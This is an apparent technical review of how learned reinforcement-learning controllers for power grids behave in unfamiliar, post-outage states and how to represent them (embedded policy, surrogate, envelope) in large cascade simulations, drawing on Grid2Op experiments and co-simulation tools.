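# Representing Learned Controllers in Large Infrastructure Simulations When Their Behavior in Unfamiliar States Is Unknown

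## What a learned controller is and what a large simulation needs from it

Infrastructure simulations are computer models of the networks that supply electricity, water, gas and communications. Engineers use them to estimate how the failure of one component, such as a power line, can spread to others, and the likely size of the resulting outage. The models include both the physical equipment and the devices that control it, such as relays that disconnect faulty lines, regulators that adjust generators, and programs that cut off some customers to keep supplying the rest. Most of these devices turn measurements into actions using a rule written by an engineer, whereas a learned controller uses a rule produced by training, usually in the form of a neural network.

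Developers know how a learned controller behaves in states resembling those used in training, but a large failure drives the infrastructure into other states, where the controller's action can determine whether the failure stops or spreads. The modeler still has to represent the controller in the simulation, and can run the trained controller itself, substitute simpler rules that imitate it, or work with a set of actions wide enough to contain whatever it might do. Any of these choices can raise or lower the estimated size of an outage. Most direct evidence comes from power grids, and much of the argument for water, gas and other networks rests on analogy.

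### From observation to action

A controller's policy is a function from what the controller observes to the action it takes. For a conventional protection relay, this function can be written in one line. *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (Meyur, 2022) defines it as 1 (the relay trips its line) if a measured quantity such as current lies inside a fixed zone, and 0 (the relay leaves the line in service) otherwise. Anyone who knows the zone can predict what a healthy relay will do, even at a current nobody has measured.

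Learned policies have far longer inputs. The inputs to the controller in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) include 37 numbers describing load, the loading ratios and control states of 59 lines, and the operating levels of 10 generators. Its actions include setting a generator to one of five power levels. Designers choose what goes into the observation. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) concluded in *Learning to Run Power Networks* that an effective controller for rearranging a grid's connections needs an observation restricted to line loads. A neural network that receives only line loads gives the same output for any two grid states with the same line loads, even if the states differ in other ways.

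Reinforcement learning trains such a policy by trial and error in a simulator. The simulator starts from some grid state, and the policy picks an action. The simulator then computes the next state and a number called the reward, which is high when, for example, no line is overloaded and every customer has power. After many such steps, an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that actions followed by high total reward become more probable. The next run usually starts with different demand or a different line out of service. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) uses a method of this sort to train a small neural network with two hidden layers, which outputs a probability for each available change to the grid's layout.

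This procedure does not determine the network's action in states that the runs never reached. The network still returns an action in those states, because its formula accepts any list of numbers of the right length, and the output does not show whether the action is well practised or arbitrary.

The training distribution is the set of states that occurred in training, weighted by how often each occurred. It depends on the scenarios the designers chose and also on the policy, because as a controller gets better at preventing overloads, its training runs contain fewer heavily overloaded states. An off-distribution state is a system state unlike those in training, so good performance in training is little guide to how the policy will act there. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* deliberately tested a policy in such states by training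 it only on a test grid with 14 buses (the nodes where lines meet) and then running it on larger grids without retraining. Only experiment can show whether a policy acts well in off-distribution states.

### What each kind of system model needs

A regional grid might use a learned controller that reads the loading of each line and, when lines overload, sheds load by disconnecting blocks of customers. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) describes an earlier formulation of this task as a sequence of decisions, which reduced the whole grid to three quantities: the number of failed lines, the largest capacity among them, and whether the cascade has ended. The controller in this example trained on richer observations, but only on contingencies with a single line out. A contingency is the loss of one or more components, written N-1 for the loss of one and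 N-k for the loss of k.

The system model is the large simulation of one or more infrastructure sectors that includes the controller. What the modeler has to supply depends on this model.

A system dynamics model tracks totals, such as a region's demand or the water in its reservoirs, with equations for how fast each total changes. It doesn't represent individual power lines, so the load-shedding controller enters the model as a curve giving the fraction of regional demand disconnected at each level of overall overload. The modeler has to produce this curve by averaging the controller's actions over many detailed grid states, and the result depends on which states are included.

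An agent-based model represents many separate devices, firms or people, each with its own decision rule, and computes the behavior of the whole system from their interactions. The controller is one of these agents, and the model needs a rule it can apply to the controller's surroundings, such as "if line 12 stays above 110% of its rating for ten minutes, disconnect block C".

Co-simulation runs separate simulators together, perhaps one for power flow and one for water pressure, while a coordinator synchronizes their clocks and passes values between them. It needs an action from the controller at every time step when the controller operates. Meyur's simulator covers only the grid, but its loop shows where that action would go: the program solves the physics, finds which relays trip, removes the lines they disconnect, identifies isolated substations, and advances the clock. A controller inside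 the loop changes the state from which the next step starts. Engineers call this a closed loop, unlike a test on recorded states, where the controller's output does not affect later states. *Initial Review of Methods for Cascading Failure Analysis* (Baldick, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2008) puts electromechanical effects at milliseconds and the heating of lines at tens of minutes, so a policy that acted every few minutes in training needs an explicit schedule in a simulator with much finer steps.

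### Why a cascade leads out of the training distribution

A cascade is a sequence of failures in which earlier ones cause later ones. *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) explains that when a line fails, the power it carried moves to other lines according to circuit laws. Each failure leaves the system weaker and more heavily loaded than before. The network also has a new shape, so a given pattern of line loads no longer responds to load shedding as it did when the policy was trained. Loads can also exceed the highest values in the training runs.

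The next failure may also be far away. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) traced real outages across one North American utility's grid. In the cascades that spread, 60% of the steps from one group of outages to the next led to a line that was neither the same line nor a neighbor, and half of the steps covered more than 100 miles. A controller that observes only one district would receive little warning of many of these outages.

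Designers can widen the training set, but they can't cover every combination of failures. In a review of cascade risk assessment methods for an IEEE task force, Vaiman, Bell and colleagues calculate that a grid with more than 10,000 components has over 10¹¹ possible triple losses, even if the order of the losses is ignored. If designers instead drew contingencies at their historical frequencies, the policy would rarely encounter the late stages of a cascade during training. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) sorted 10,942 automatic line outages from 14 years into 6,687 cascades. Of these, 84% went no further than the initial outages, and only 0.7%, or about 47, reached ten or more outages.

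The controller's own actions can also lead to unfamiliar states. Suppose two lines are out and a third carries 160% of its rating, but training never went past 120%. If the controller sheds no load, the overload persists and the line trips, which takes 30 minutes in the simulated grid of *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*. If it sheds far too much, generation exceeds demand and the frequency rises. Meyur describes how generators can trip for this reason after automatic load shedding. In both cases, an action taken in an unfamiliar state leads to another state that is probably even less familiar. A test on recorded states cannot reveal this, because the controller's actions don't change the recording.

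Baldick and colleagues list control devices among the causal links in cascades, whether the devices react correctly or incorrectly, but they found in 2008 that commercial stability programs usually assumed protection and control would operate as expected. This older practice offers little help with a learned controller in an off-distribution state, because nobody has a firm expectation of how the controller will behave.

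### Cascade estimates and the propagation ratio

A cascade estimate is the system model's output about cascades, usually a distribution of their sizes, an expected loss or a bound. For cascade size, *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2022) lists unserved demand, in megawatts or megawatt-hours, and the number of line outages, either in total or by generation. A generation is a group of failures that results from the group before it.

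The propagation ratio, written λ, is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, model a cascade with it as follows. An initial disturbance causes θ failures on average. Each of these independently causes λ more on average, each of those causes λ more, and so on. The expected total is

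θ + θλ + θλ² + θλ³ + … = θ/(1 − λ), for λ below 1.

With θ = 1 and λ = 0.6, successive generations average 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and so on failures, for a total of 1/0.4 = 2.5. At λ = 1 the sum is infinite, and above 1 a cascade may grow until no components are left to fail.

The θ in this formula is an average that includes disturbances with no failures, but many simulators start every run with at least one failure. For that case, Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki (2010), in *Testing branching process estimators of cascading failure with data from a simulation*, divide the result by 1 − e^(−θ), assuming that the initial failures follow a Poisson distribution. The worked example then gives about 3.95 instead of 2.5, so one model's result can be more than 50% higher than another's only because it leaves out runs with no failures.

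Measured values are often lower than 0.6. In the 14-year utility record, λ was 0.28 overall, or about 1.39 total outages for every initial one. It was 0.13 in cascades without bad weather and 0.55 in cascades with bad weather. The higher figure may overstate propagation because it includes outages that storms caused independently.

A controller affects the expected size by changing λ. *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation* shows that if each potential failure becomes a real one only with probability p, the ratio falls from λ to pλ. Suppose λ would be 0.8 on the example grid without load shedding. If the controller averts a quarter of the failures, λ falls to 0.6 and the expected size is 2.5. If it averts none, the expected size is 5, and if its actions raise λ to 0.9, the expected size is 10. The same change in λ has a larger effect on the expected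 size when λ is closer to 1.

Using one λ for the whole cascade may hide the error in question, since the controller is likely to be in familiar states at first and in unfamiliar ones later. If it works as intended for the first two rounds of propagation and fails to help after that, λ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the expected size becomes 1 + 0.6 + 0.36/(1 − 0.8) = 3.4. This is over a third more than 2.5, but every cascade that stops early looks the same as before.

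The average also hides the rare large events. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) examines six years of outages on a local distribution grid in the northeastern United States. Its events are clusters of outages that overlap in time, many of them due to trees and weather, so not all are cascades in the strict sense. Among 558 events with ten or more outages, the largest had 1,540. The sizes varied so much that an index built on raw counts would need about 1,090 large events, nearly 12 years of data, for a standard error of 10%. Simulations can also need many samples. *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation* mentions 60,000 runs for the size distribution of a single 382-bus grid. Whatever represents the controller has to produce actions in all of those runs.

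When failures cross between sectors, a table replaces the single number λ. In *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, Qi, Ju and Sun (2014) let each entry give the expected number of failures of one type that follow from one failure of another. The table's largest eigenvalue, which measures growth from one generation to the next, takes the role of λ. A load-shedding controller that cuts power to a pumping station would raise the power-to-water entry. Qi and colleagues propose the method for such coupled systems but tested it only on simulated power outages.

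### Three ways to represent the controller

Return to the moment when two lines are out and a third carries 160% of its rating.

The modeler can use an embedded policy, which is the trained network itself run inside the system model. At each step the program assembles the observation in the format used in training, passes it to the network and applies the resulting action. At 160% the network still returns an action, perhaps "shed 4% of load", and the simulation continues. The real controller would take the same action if it runs the same network and its sensors would deliver the same numbers. The cascade estimate is a distribution over many such runs.

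A surrogate is a simpler rule set or decision tree fitted to imitate the trained network. The modeler records many pairs of observations and actions, then fits rules to them, such as "above 110% on any line, disconnect block A; above 110% on two lines, disconnect block B as well". At 160%, the surrogate applies its rule for high loadings, which was fitted to pairs recorded at 120% and below unless the modeler deliberately queried the network at higher loadings. The modeler can use these rules directly in an agent-based model, or average them over grid states to get the response curve for a system dynamics model. The simulation again estimates a distribution of cascade sizes, but for a grid controlled by the surrogate.

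An envelope represents the controller by a set of actions instead of a single one. The set is guaranteed to contain every action the controller could take in a stated range of states, such as all states with up to two lines out and loadings up to 160%. An analysis of the controller's weights might show that it sheds between 0 and 15% of load anywhere in that range. Without such an analysis, the modeler can still use a crude envelope that runs from shedding nothing to disconnecting every block the hardware can reach. The modeler then searches the system model for the worst outcome that any sequence of actions in the envelope could produce, which gives an upper bound on the size of the cascade.

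## How learned grid controllers perform on outages they were not trained on

Many of the public experiments on learned grid controllers run policies in closed loop in one simulator, Grid2Op, or in the competitions built on it. The experiments differ in what they change between training and test. Some use new patterns of demand and generation on the same grid, some take out a line that was in service throughout training, and some move the policy to another grid. A policy that copes with one of these changes can fail at another.

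### Grid2Op and the competitions

RTE, which operates France's transmission grid, developed the open-source software Grid2Op. With partners, it also launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, in which teams submit controllers meant to keep a simulated grid running. Most entries combine a learned policy with hand-written rules, and researchers call the combination an agent.

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) turns the simulator's grids into a set of standard tasks. Time advances in five-minute steps. At each step the agent receives every generator's output, every load's demand, and every line's loading and status. It also receives how long each line has been overloaded and any waiting period before the agent may switch it again.

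The agent can disconnect or reconnect lines, and it can rearrange substations. Each substation has two busbars, which are conductors that equipment attaches to. Moving a line from one busbar to the other changes the paths power can take, at almost no cost. Marchesini and colleagues count 55 such rearrangements for a substation that joins four lines, two generators and one load, and more than 65,000 for some substations on their larger grids. The agent can also change the output of generators and, on some grids, charge or discharge batteries. It cannot cut off customers.

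If a line stays overloaded for more than two steps in RL2Grid, the simulator disconnects it, and other lines may then overload. The episode ends in failure as soon as generation no longer meets demand or part of the grid becomes isolated. Otherwise it runs to its full length, which is a month in RL2Grid, a week in the 2022 competition and a day in some studies.

Line outages come either from maintenance, which follows a schedule the agent receives in advance, or from a program called the opponent, which disconnects lines without warning, often at random. For example, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, used an opponent that removes a random line for four hours, twice a day. Training against such an opponent may already have covered the loss of every line the opponent can disconnect, so an unannounced outage does not necessarily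 produce an off-distribution state.

### Ordinary algorithms on larger grids

As a baseline for judging performance on unfamiliar outages, Marchesini and colleagues' results show how well learned controllers do under the conditions they train in. They ran three widely used algorithms, each choosing among 50 topology actions. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly in small steps, a deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each available action and picks the highest, and soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a reward for varied behavior. The survival rate is the share of the month's steps that the grid gets through before the episode ends. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the algorithm alone, and the second is for the better of two versions with a hand-written rule added.

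| Grid and outages | PPO | DQN | SAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 substations, maintenance only | 0.74 / 0.99 | 0.07 / 0.86 | 0.17 / 0.56 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and random outages | 0.06 / 0.29 | 0.04 / 0.19 | 0.01 / 0.13 |
| 118 substations, maintenance only | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.06 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 0.04 / 0.28 | 0.07 / 0.27 | 0.01 / 0.19 |

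Under both rules, the neural network acts only when at least one line reaches 95% of its capacity. Below that threshold, one rule makes the agent do nothing, and the other returns the grid to its original layout. With either rule, PPO nearly completes the month on the smallest grid. On the larger grids, the highest survival rate in the table is 0.29, or about eight days. Agents that adjusted generators instead of the layout had a survival rate of at most 0.25 on any grid.

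These survival rates were measured during training, so they aren't evidence about unfamiliar outages. Training was also limited to 48 hours of computing, and longer training might raise them. Scores on the 118-substation grid were as low without random outages as with them, which suggests that the grid's size is the main difficulty. A modeler who embedded one of these policies in a regional system model would get frequent collapses even in familiar states, and would overestimate cascades for any grid whose real controller was better trained.

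### Attacks on the competition winners of 2020

The competition winners were much stronger agents. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested two of them, KAIST and PARL, by training a second network to cause blackouts. This adversary was rewarded for lowering the agent's reward. It could disconnect a line at most once every 50 steps, or a little over four hours, and chose from about a sixth of the grid's lines. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss alone caused an immediate blackout.

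The next table gives the average number of steps before a blackout, out of a possible 864, which is three days.

| Agent and grid | No attack | Random line cuts | Learned adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KAIST, 14 buses | 813 | 343 | 160 |
| KAIST, 36 substations | 738 | 55 | 35 |
| PARL, 36 substations | 864 | 104 | 7 |

The scores fell as sharply. The KAIST agent was scored on a scale where 0 is the score of an agent that takes no action on an undisturbed grid and 100 is perfect operation. On the 36-substation grid, it scored 41 without attacks, −68 with random cuts and −81 against the learned adversary.

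Random line cuts alone reduced the KAIST agent's performance on the larger grid from 738 steps to 55, so most of the damage came from losing lines at all rather than from the adversary's choice of lines. The random-cut result is also more useful for estimating cascades, because storms and equipment faults don't specifically hit the line whose loss would hurt a particular controller most. A modeler who treated the adversary's success rate as a failure probability would therefore overestimate cascades. Even the random cuts were far more frequent than line failures on most real grids.

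It is unclear how many of these blackouts the policies caused. An adversary trained against the KAIST agent also worked against the third-placed agent from the same competition, cutting its average survival time from 451 steps to 98. Pan and colleagues conclude that the adversary had learned which lines are critical and was not exploiting quirks of one agent. If so, some of the blackouts might have happened whatever the agent did. The policy still mattered, because the third-placed agent lasted 98 steps against this adversary and the KAIST agent only 18, even though the KAIST agent did much better on an undisturbed grid.

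Pan and colleagues then continued the KAIST agent's training with the adversary active. In a separate set of runs on the larger grid, this raised the agent's average survival against the learned adversary from 46 steps to 333, and its score from −77 to −39. Random cuts are a fairer test because this training did not include them, and against those the average rose from 65 steps to 308. The agent completed all 864 steps when nobody attacked. Training against random cuts instead helped much less, with the agent lasting 102 steps against random cuts and only 24 against the learned adversary. The type of outage used in training therefore mattered a great deal, but even the best version usually lost the grid on the second day when under attack.

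Later results are mixed. On a 14-bus grid, the networks of de Jong and colleagues completed 85 to 88% of days with random outages, compared with 47% for an agent that did nothing. Simulating each proposed action before carrying it out raised this to 89 to 91%. However, these tests were easier than those in 2021, because the opponent cut two lines a day rather than up to nearly six, and the controller had to keep the grid running for one day rather than three. The higher percentages therefore don't establish that learned controllers have become more robust, and failures on larger grids remained common.

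### The grid just before failure

*Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) collected such failures on the 118-bus grid of the 2022 competition. Three agents ran through 1,662 week-long scenarios, ten times each with different random events. The first agent never acted. The second used a learned policy when a line passed 95% of its capacity, and the third added a search for a better overall layout when loading was between 85% and 95%. The passive agent failed in 16,474 of its 16,620 runs, the second in 11,695 (about 70%) and the third in 11,466 (about 69%). The scenarios came from the competition's training environment, so unfamiliar demand probably explains few of these failures.

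Lehna and colleagues then grouped the 39,635 failures by 13 measurements of the grid, taken one step before the end. Five groups emerged:

- In 39% of failures, the grid's layout differed widely from the original, with 5.5 substations changed on average.
- In 30%, several lines were out (3.9 on average) and the most heavily loaded line averaged 143% of its capacity.
- In 23%, demand was lower than at the start of the run.
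- In 7%, power flows on the lines had risen steeply.
- In 1%, some generators had risen to many times their initial output, partly because every scenario starts at night.

The group with several lines out looks most like a cascade in progress. It includes 9,225 of the passive agent's failures but only 1,360 and 1,424 of the other two agents' failures, so the learned policies, together with the rules around them, seem to have prevented many cascades of overloads. Most of the learned agents' failures, 61% and 58%, happened with the layout heavily changed. These agents may have switched the grid into arrangements from which they could not recover, but this can't be confirmed from the groups, which describe the state before a failure and not its cause. Runs that ended with a heavily changed layout also lasted longest, with a median of 41 hours, which left more time for changes to accumulate.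 This group also includes 10% of the passive agent's failures, although that agent never switched anything.

One clear cause of failure was that the opponent often cut a line between two particular substations. The lines still supplying the customers there then overloaded and failed within three steps. The agents had no action that could prevent this, because they could not reduce demand. Lehna and colleagues call it a design error. It accounts for 4,057 failures, about a tenth of the total, and a modeler who used the raw failure rate would blame the controller for these too.

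Lehna and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict failure up to 25 minutes ahead. It distinguished failing from surviving states with 87% accuracy, and did equally well on a separate set of scenarios supplied by RTE. It was least reliable at the longest range, predicting survival for 38% of states 25 minutes before a failure. They attribute this to sudden line cuts that could not be predicted from the earlier state.

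### Outages missing from the training data

Measuring the effect of unfamiliarity itself requires a comparison with a controller that trained on the same outages. De Jong and colleagues make this comparison. They trained neural networks to imitate an expert program that simulates the available actions and picks the best. The training data covered the full 14-bus grid and six versions of it, each with one line missing. The test used two further versions, each missing a line that had always been in service during training.

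A plain neural network chose the expert's action 76.6% of the time on grids like those in training, but only 34.7% of the time on two unseen grids with missing lines. A graph neural network, which passes information along the grid's connections, fell much less, from 78.5% to 65.1%. A graph neural network trained on the two grids with missing lines reached 80.7%, so these grids were not inherently harder to learn.

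The drop almost disappears in closed loop. The plain network completed 86.3% of days when random outages came from the familiar set and 83.7% when they came from the unseen set. The graph network completed 87.8% and 88.0%, respectively. De Jong and colleagues suggest that several actions are often good enough and that many of the mistakes fall on a few difficult days.

However, the unseen outages were also easier. An agent that did nothing completed 47% of days with the familiar outages and 54% with the unseen ones, so a controller unaffected by the change should have improved. A graph network trained on the unseen outages completed 92.7% of days, so a failure rate of about 7% was achievable. Without that training, the graph network failed on 12% of days and the plain network on 16%. These increases in failures are sizeable, but far smaller than the drop in agreement with the expert might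 suggest. A modeler who relied on that agreement alone would probably overestimate cascades. Comparing only the survival rates on familiar and unseen outages would miss most of the effect.

The experiment covers only two outages on one small grid, and tests only imitation learning. A survey, *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* (2024), likewise finds that graph networks are more effective than plain neural networks on unseen layouts and on grids of other sizes, but notes that moving from simulation to real operation remains difficult.

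### Where learned controllers hold up

Learned controllers did better in a test that used new demand and generation patterns but no new outages. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) trained 11 kinds of policy on a 14-bus grid and tested them on patterns kept out of training. The best graph network completed 96.7% of episodes. A plain network completed 92.9%, with more variation between training runs, and the weakest design completed 86.7%. On a small grid, new demand patterns alone cause these policies little trouble.

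In *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch*, Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues (2026) trained policies to charge and discharge batteries on a local distribution network so as to cut electricity costs while keeping voltages within limits. They used one layout each of a 34-bus and a 69-bus network for training, then ran the policies on six altered layouts of each. Some alterations moved one or two connections within a branch, and others reattached a whole branch elsewhere.

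Accuracy here is the cost saved as a percentage of what an optimizer with perfect knowledge of future prices and demand would save. It averaged about 75% on the 34-bus grid and 55% on the 69-bus grid, and it stayed close to those levels in most of the altered layouts. However, one type of graph network fell from 73% to about 55% in two of the 34-bus cases. Plain networks also transferred to the altered layouts. The graph networks had no consistent advantage over them on cost, but on the 69-bus grid they had smaller voltage violations than the plain network in every altered layout.

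This is good evidence that a learned controller can tolerate some change in its network, but weaker evidence about outages, because every bus stayed connected and no equipment had failed. A battery policy that follows prices can also save money without much knowledge of the network's layout, whereas a controller trying to relieve an overloaded line has to account for where power will flow next.

Gao and colleagues also transferred their graph policies between the two networks without retraining. Savings fell to about 50% of the optimizer's when a policy trained on the 69-bus network ran the 34-bus one, and to about 30% in the other direction. One policy left costs higher than with no battery control. Voltage violations increased in both directions. The plain neural networks could not be transferred because their inputs have a fixed length tied to the number of buses. *Hierarchical Reinforcement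 Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* also transferred its policy to larger grids, and added a shield that checks actions as the grid runs. The shield can improve survival regardless of what the policy has learned.

The poor results on a different grid may overstate how badly a controller would perform in a cascade, which usually leaves it on its own grid. The good results with new demand are too optimistic, because a cascade removes equipment. The test with missing lines is the closest match, but each unseen network tested by de Jong and colleagues had lost only one line. The late stages of a cascade are much further from the training conditions. If performance worsens with that distance, a cascade estimate based on the failure rate under one unfamiliar outage will be too low.

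### What the tests leave out

A Grid2Op episode ends when the first customers lose supply or the first part of the grid becomes isolated, but a cascade estimate mostly concerns what happens afterward. The survival rate counts the loss of one small town and the collapse of the whole grid as the same failure. It can suggest how often a controller fails to contain a disturbance, but it doesn't give the distribution of cascade sizes or the propagation ratio, λ, for the later stages.

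Protection is also much simpler than on a real grid. Marchesini and colleagues describe only one automatic trip, which disconnects a line after a sustained overload. Real relays also react to faults and to abnormal voltage or frequency, and some have defects that show only during a disturbance. Meyur describes generators tripping after excessive load shedding, which Marchesini and colleagues do not mention.

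Voltage collapse, a progressive fall in voltage that can black out an area within seconds or minutes, is missing for a related reason. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) classifies the competition work and related learning methods as steady-state control, which calculates the grid's condition after it has settled. A simulator that does this every five minutes can't follow a collapse that begins and ends between two steps. RL2Grid's agents also don't observe voltage or reactive power, the component of power that supports voltage.

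These omissions bias the survival rates in opposite directions. Because the simulator leaves out detailed protection and fast voltage changes, an agent may survive runs in which a real grid would fail. But real operators can shed load, and according to Marchesini and colleagues they try above all else to prevent lines from overheating, so they might save some of the runs that the simulator counts as lost. The published scores don't show which effect is larger.

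Marchesini and colleagues list further gaps: real transmission grids can have thousands of buses, the demand data are realistic but synthetic, and random outages do not test the loss of every component, which operators must check. All of these tests concern electricity. A learned controller for pumps or gas compressors would face different physics and protection, so survival rates from Grid2Op cannot be used for it.

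## Running the trained network inside the simulation

A Grid2Op run stops when the first customers lose supply, so a modeler who wants a distribution of cascade sizes has to put the trained network into a system model that keeps running after that point. Copying the network is easy, but connecting it to the simulators is harder because the connecting software determines what the network receives and what happens to its output.

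### One time step

Take a policy that reads the loading of one line and sheds load when the loading gets high. Loading, written ρ, is the line's current divided by its thermal limit, the definition that *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) gives for Grid2Op. In a co-simulation, one step runs as follows:

1. The power-flow simulator solves the state of the grid and publishes the result, say 800 amperes on a line with a limit of 500.
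2. The coordinator passes this value to the controller's program, either directly or through a simulated communication network.
3. An adapter, a short program around the neural network, converts the value into the format used in training. Here it divides 800 by 500 to get ρ = 1.6, and it may then rescale or limit the number.
4. The network computes an action, such as the fraction of load to shed.
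5. The adapter checks the action against what the equipment can do, and the coordinator delivers it to the power-flow simulator.
6. The coordinator advances the clock, and the power-flow simulator solves the grid again with less load.

Aziz, Og and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind in *Efficient Co-simulator Integration with Application to Smart Grids*, using an ordinary control algorithm instead of a trained network to control a transformer that regulates voltage. Sensor readings travel as data packets from the power-flow simulator OpenDSS to the controller over a simulated communication network, which delays them. The controller's decision travels back the same way.

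Their coordinator is mosaik, an open-source framework that uses the connections between simulators to work out which one has to run next. HELICS, another open-source coordinator, uses a broker program to control the simulators' clocks. *Transmission-and-Distribution Frequency Dynamic Co-Simulation Framework for Distributed Energy Resources Frequency Response* (2021) describes how simulators in HELICS publish their own values and subscribe to the ones they need. Aziz and colleagues note that HELICS can handle 100,000 simulators but takes considerable effort to configure. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is a standard for packaging a model as a file with common functions for setting inputs, advancing time and reading outputs, so a vendor can supply a compiled controller that other people's simulations can run.

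### Systems that researchers have built

In *Enhancing Cyber Resilience of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues (2022) used HELICS to connect learned controllers to GridLAB-D, a simulator of local distribution grids. Their 123-bus test grid contained three connected microgrids, which are small grids with their own generation. A simulated attacker altered the voltage targets of some inverters, the electronic devices that feed solar and battery power into the grid. The controllers observed voltages and added corrections to the targets, within fixed limits. At each step, a function passed the corrections to GridLAB-D and returned the new voltages and the reward.

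*Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues, 2023) describes policies trained in the GridLAB-D simulator and then moved to a real-time test bed. Each policy received six voltages, three from each of two inverters, and training used seven attack scenarios. In 300 test attacks in GridLAB-D, most rewards were high, with a tail of poorer results. The test bed recalculated the grid every 50 microseconds and captured fast switching effects that GridLAB-D leaves out. When an attack on the test bed lowered the voltage targets of all three main inverters at once, the grid lost stability without the learned controllers, but voltages stayed within bounds with them.

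This is good evidence that the policies still work in a more detailed simulator. However, the team deliberately used identical generator and inverter models on both platforms, so the comparison could not expose an error common to both. The attacks also changed settings rather than removing lines, so the result is only indirect evidence about cascades.

Roberts, Ngo and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for DER Cyber-Attack Mitigation*, built PyCIGAR, which links power simulators such as OpenDSS to a library of learning algorithms. On a simulated 37-bus grid, an attacker gained control of 15 to 50% of the inverter capacity and caused voltage oscillations. A trained policy countered them by shifting the settings of the remaining inverters. They trained the policy on the average of those inverters' observations, but then put a copy on each inverter, where it received only local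 observations. Individual readings vary more than averages do, so a copy could receive unfamiliar inputs even with every line in service. The copies still stopped the oscillations in the cases they reported.

Systems that span several sectors are less developed. Ding and Pournaras (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, argue that controllers that train and act on local information suit interdependent infrastructures. Their main example is traffic signals, and they offer a research agenda rather than a working system. Veith, Balduin and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Power Grid, ICT, and Market Without Domain Knowledge*, designed a mosaik simulation in which learning agents act in a distribution grid, its communication network and a local electricity market. They present the concept without results. *Learning-aided Bigraph Matching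 Approach to Multi-Crew Restoration of Damaged Power Networks* (2025) joins a power network to a road network, but its policy assigns repair crews after the damage and doesn't control equipment during a cascade. None of these systems includes water or gas.

### How the adapter changes the action

Suppose the example policy sheds a fraction 2·max(0, ρ − 0.9) of the load and was trained on loadings up to ρ = 1.1, where it sheds 0.4 of the load. At ρ = 1.6 the formula gives 1.4, which the actuator limits to 1.0, so the whole district loses power. If the adapter clips ρ to the training range before passing it on, the same network receives 1.1 and sheds 0.4.

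If the line's current falls in proportion to load, shedding 0.4 of the load lowers the loading from 1.6 to 0.96, just under the limit. Clipping reduces the loss from 100% of the district to 40% and avoids the generator trips that excessive shedding can cause. At ρ = 2.0, however, the same adapter setting leaves the line overloaded at 1.2, and the outage can spread if the policy doesn't act again before the line trips.

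The simulation should handle the network's inputs the same way the real device's software does. If that software clips its inputs and the simulation doesn't, the simulation produces the wrong action even with the right network. Simulation tools leave this choice to the modeler. *InfraLib* (2024), a learning environment for infrastructure maintenance, lets the user define the observation as any function of the simulated state. Veith and colleagues give each sensor and actuator a range of valid values and a test for whether a number lies inside it, but the modeler still has to decide whether a number that fails the test stops the run, gets clipped or goes through unchanged.

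Neural networks have no such simple formula, but their design also affects how they behave far from the training data. The controllers in the microgrid test bed use ReLU units, so their output, before any final limit, continues along a straight line there. PyCIGAR's network uses tanh units, which level off for large inputs, with an effect similar to clipping.

Rescaling can matter as much as clipping. Mukherjee and colleagues normalize voltages relative to their steady-state values. If a bus normally sits at 1.00 per unit and settles at 0.92 after a line trips, an adapter that keeps the old reference passes on 0.92, and the policy can respond, but one that recalculates the reference after the trip passes on 1.00, which hides the drop from the policy. A modeler without the device's software can run the simulation with each adapter and compare the two cascade estimates to see how much this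 choice affects them.

### Missing and late measurements

A cascade can also cut off the controller's inputs. *Coupling OMNeT++ and mosaik for integrated Co-Simulation of ICT-reliant Smart Grids* (2022) points out that routers and radio towers often draw their power directly from the grid. When a reading disappears, the network still needs a number in that position. If the sensor on the example line fails at ρ = 1.6, the policy sheds nothing if the adapter fills the gap with 0, but sheds 0.3 if the adapter repeats a last reading of 1.05.

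A system model in which sensors never fail will usually underestimate cascades, because the simulated controller responds to overloads that the real one would miss. It may overestimate them if the policy overreacts in unfamiliar states. For example, losing the reading at 1.6 would stop the unclipped policy from blacking out the district.

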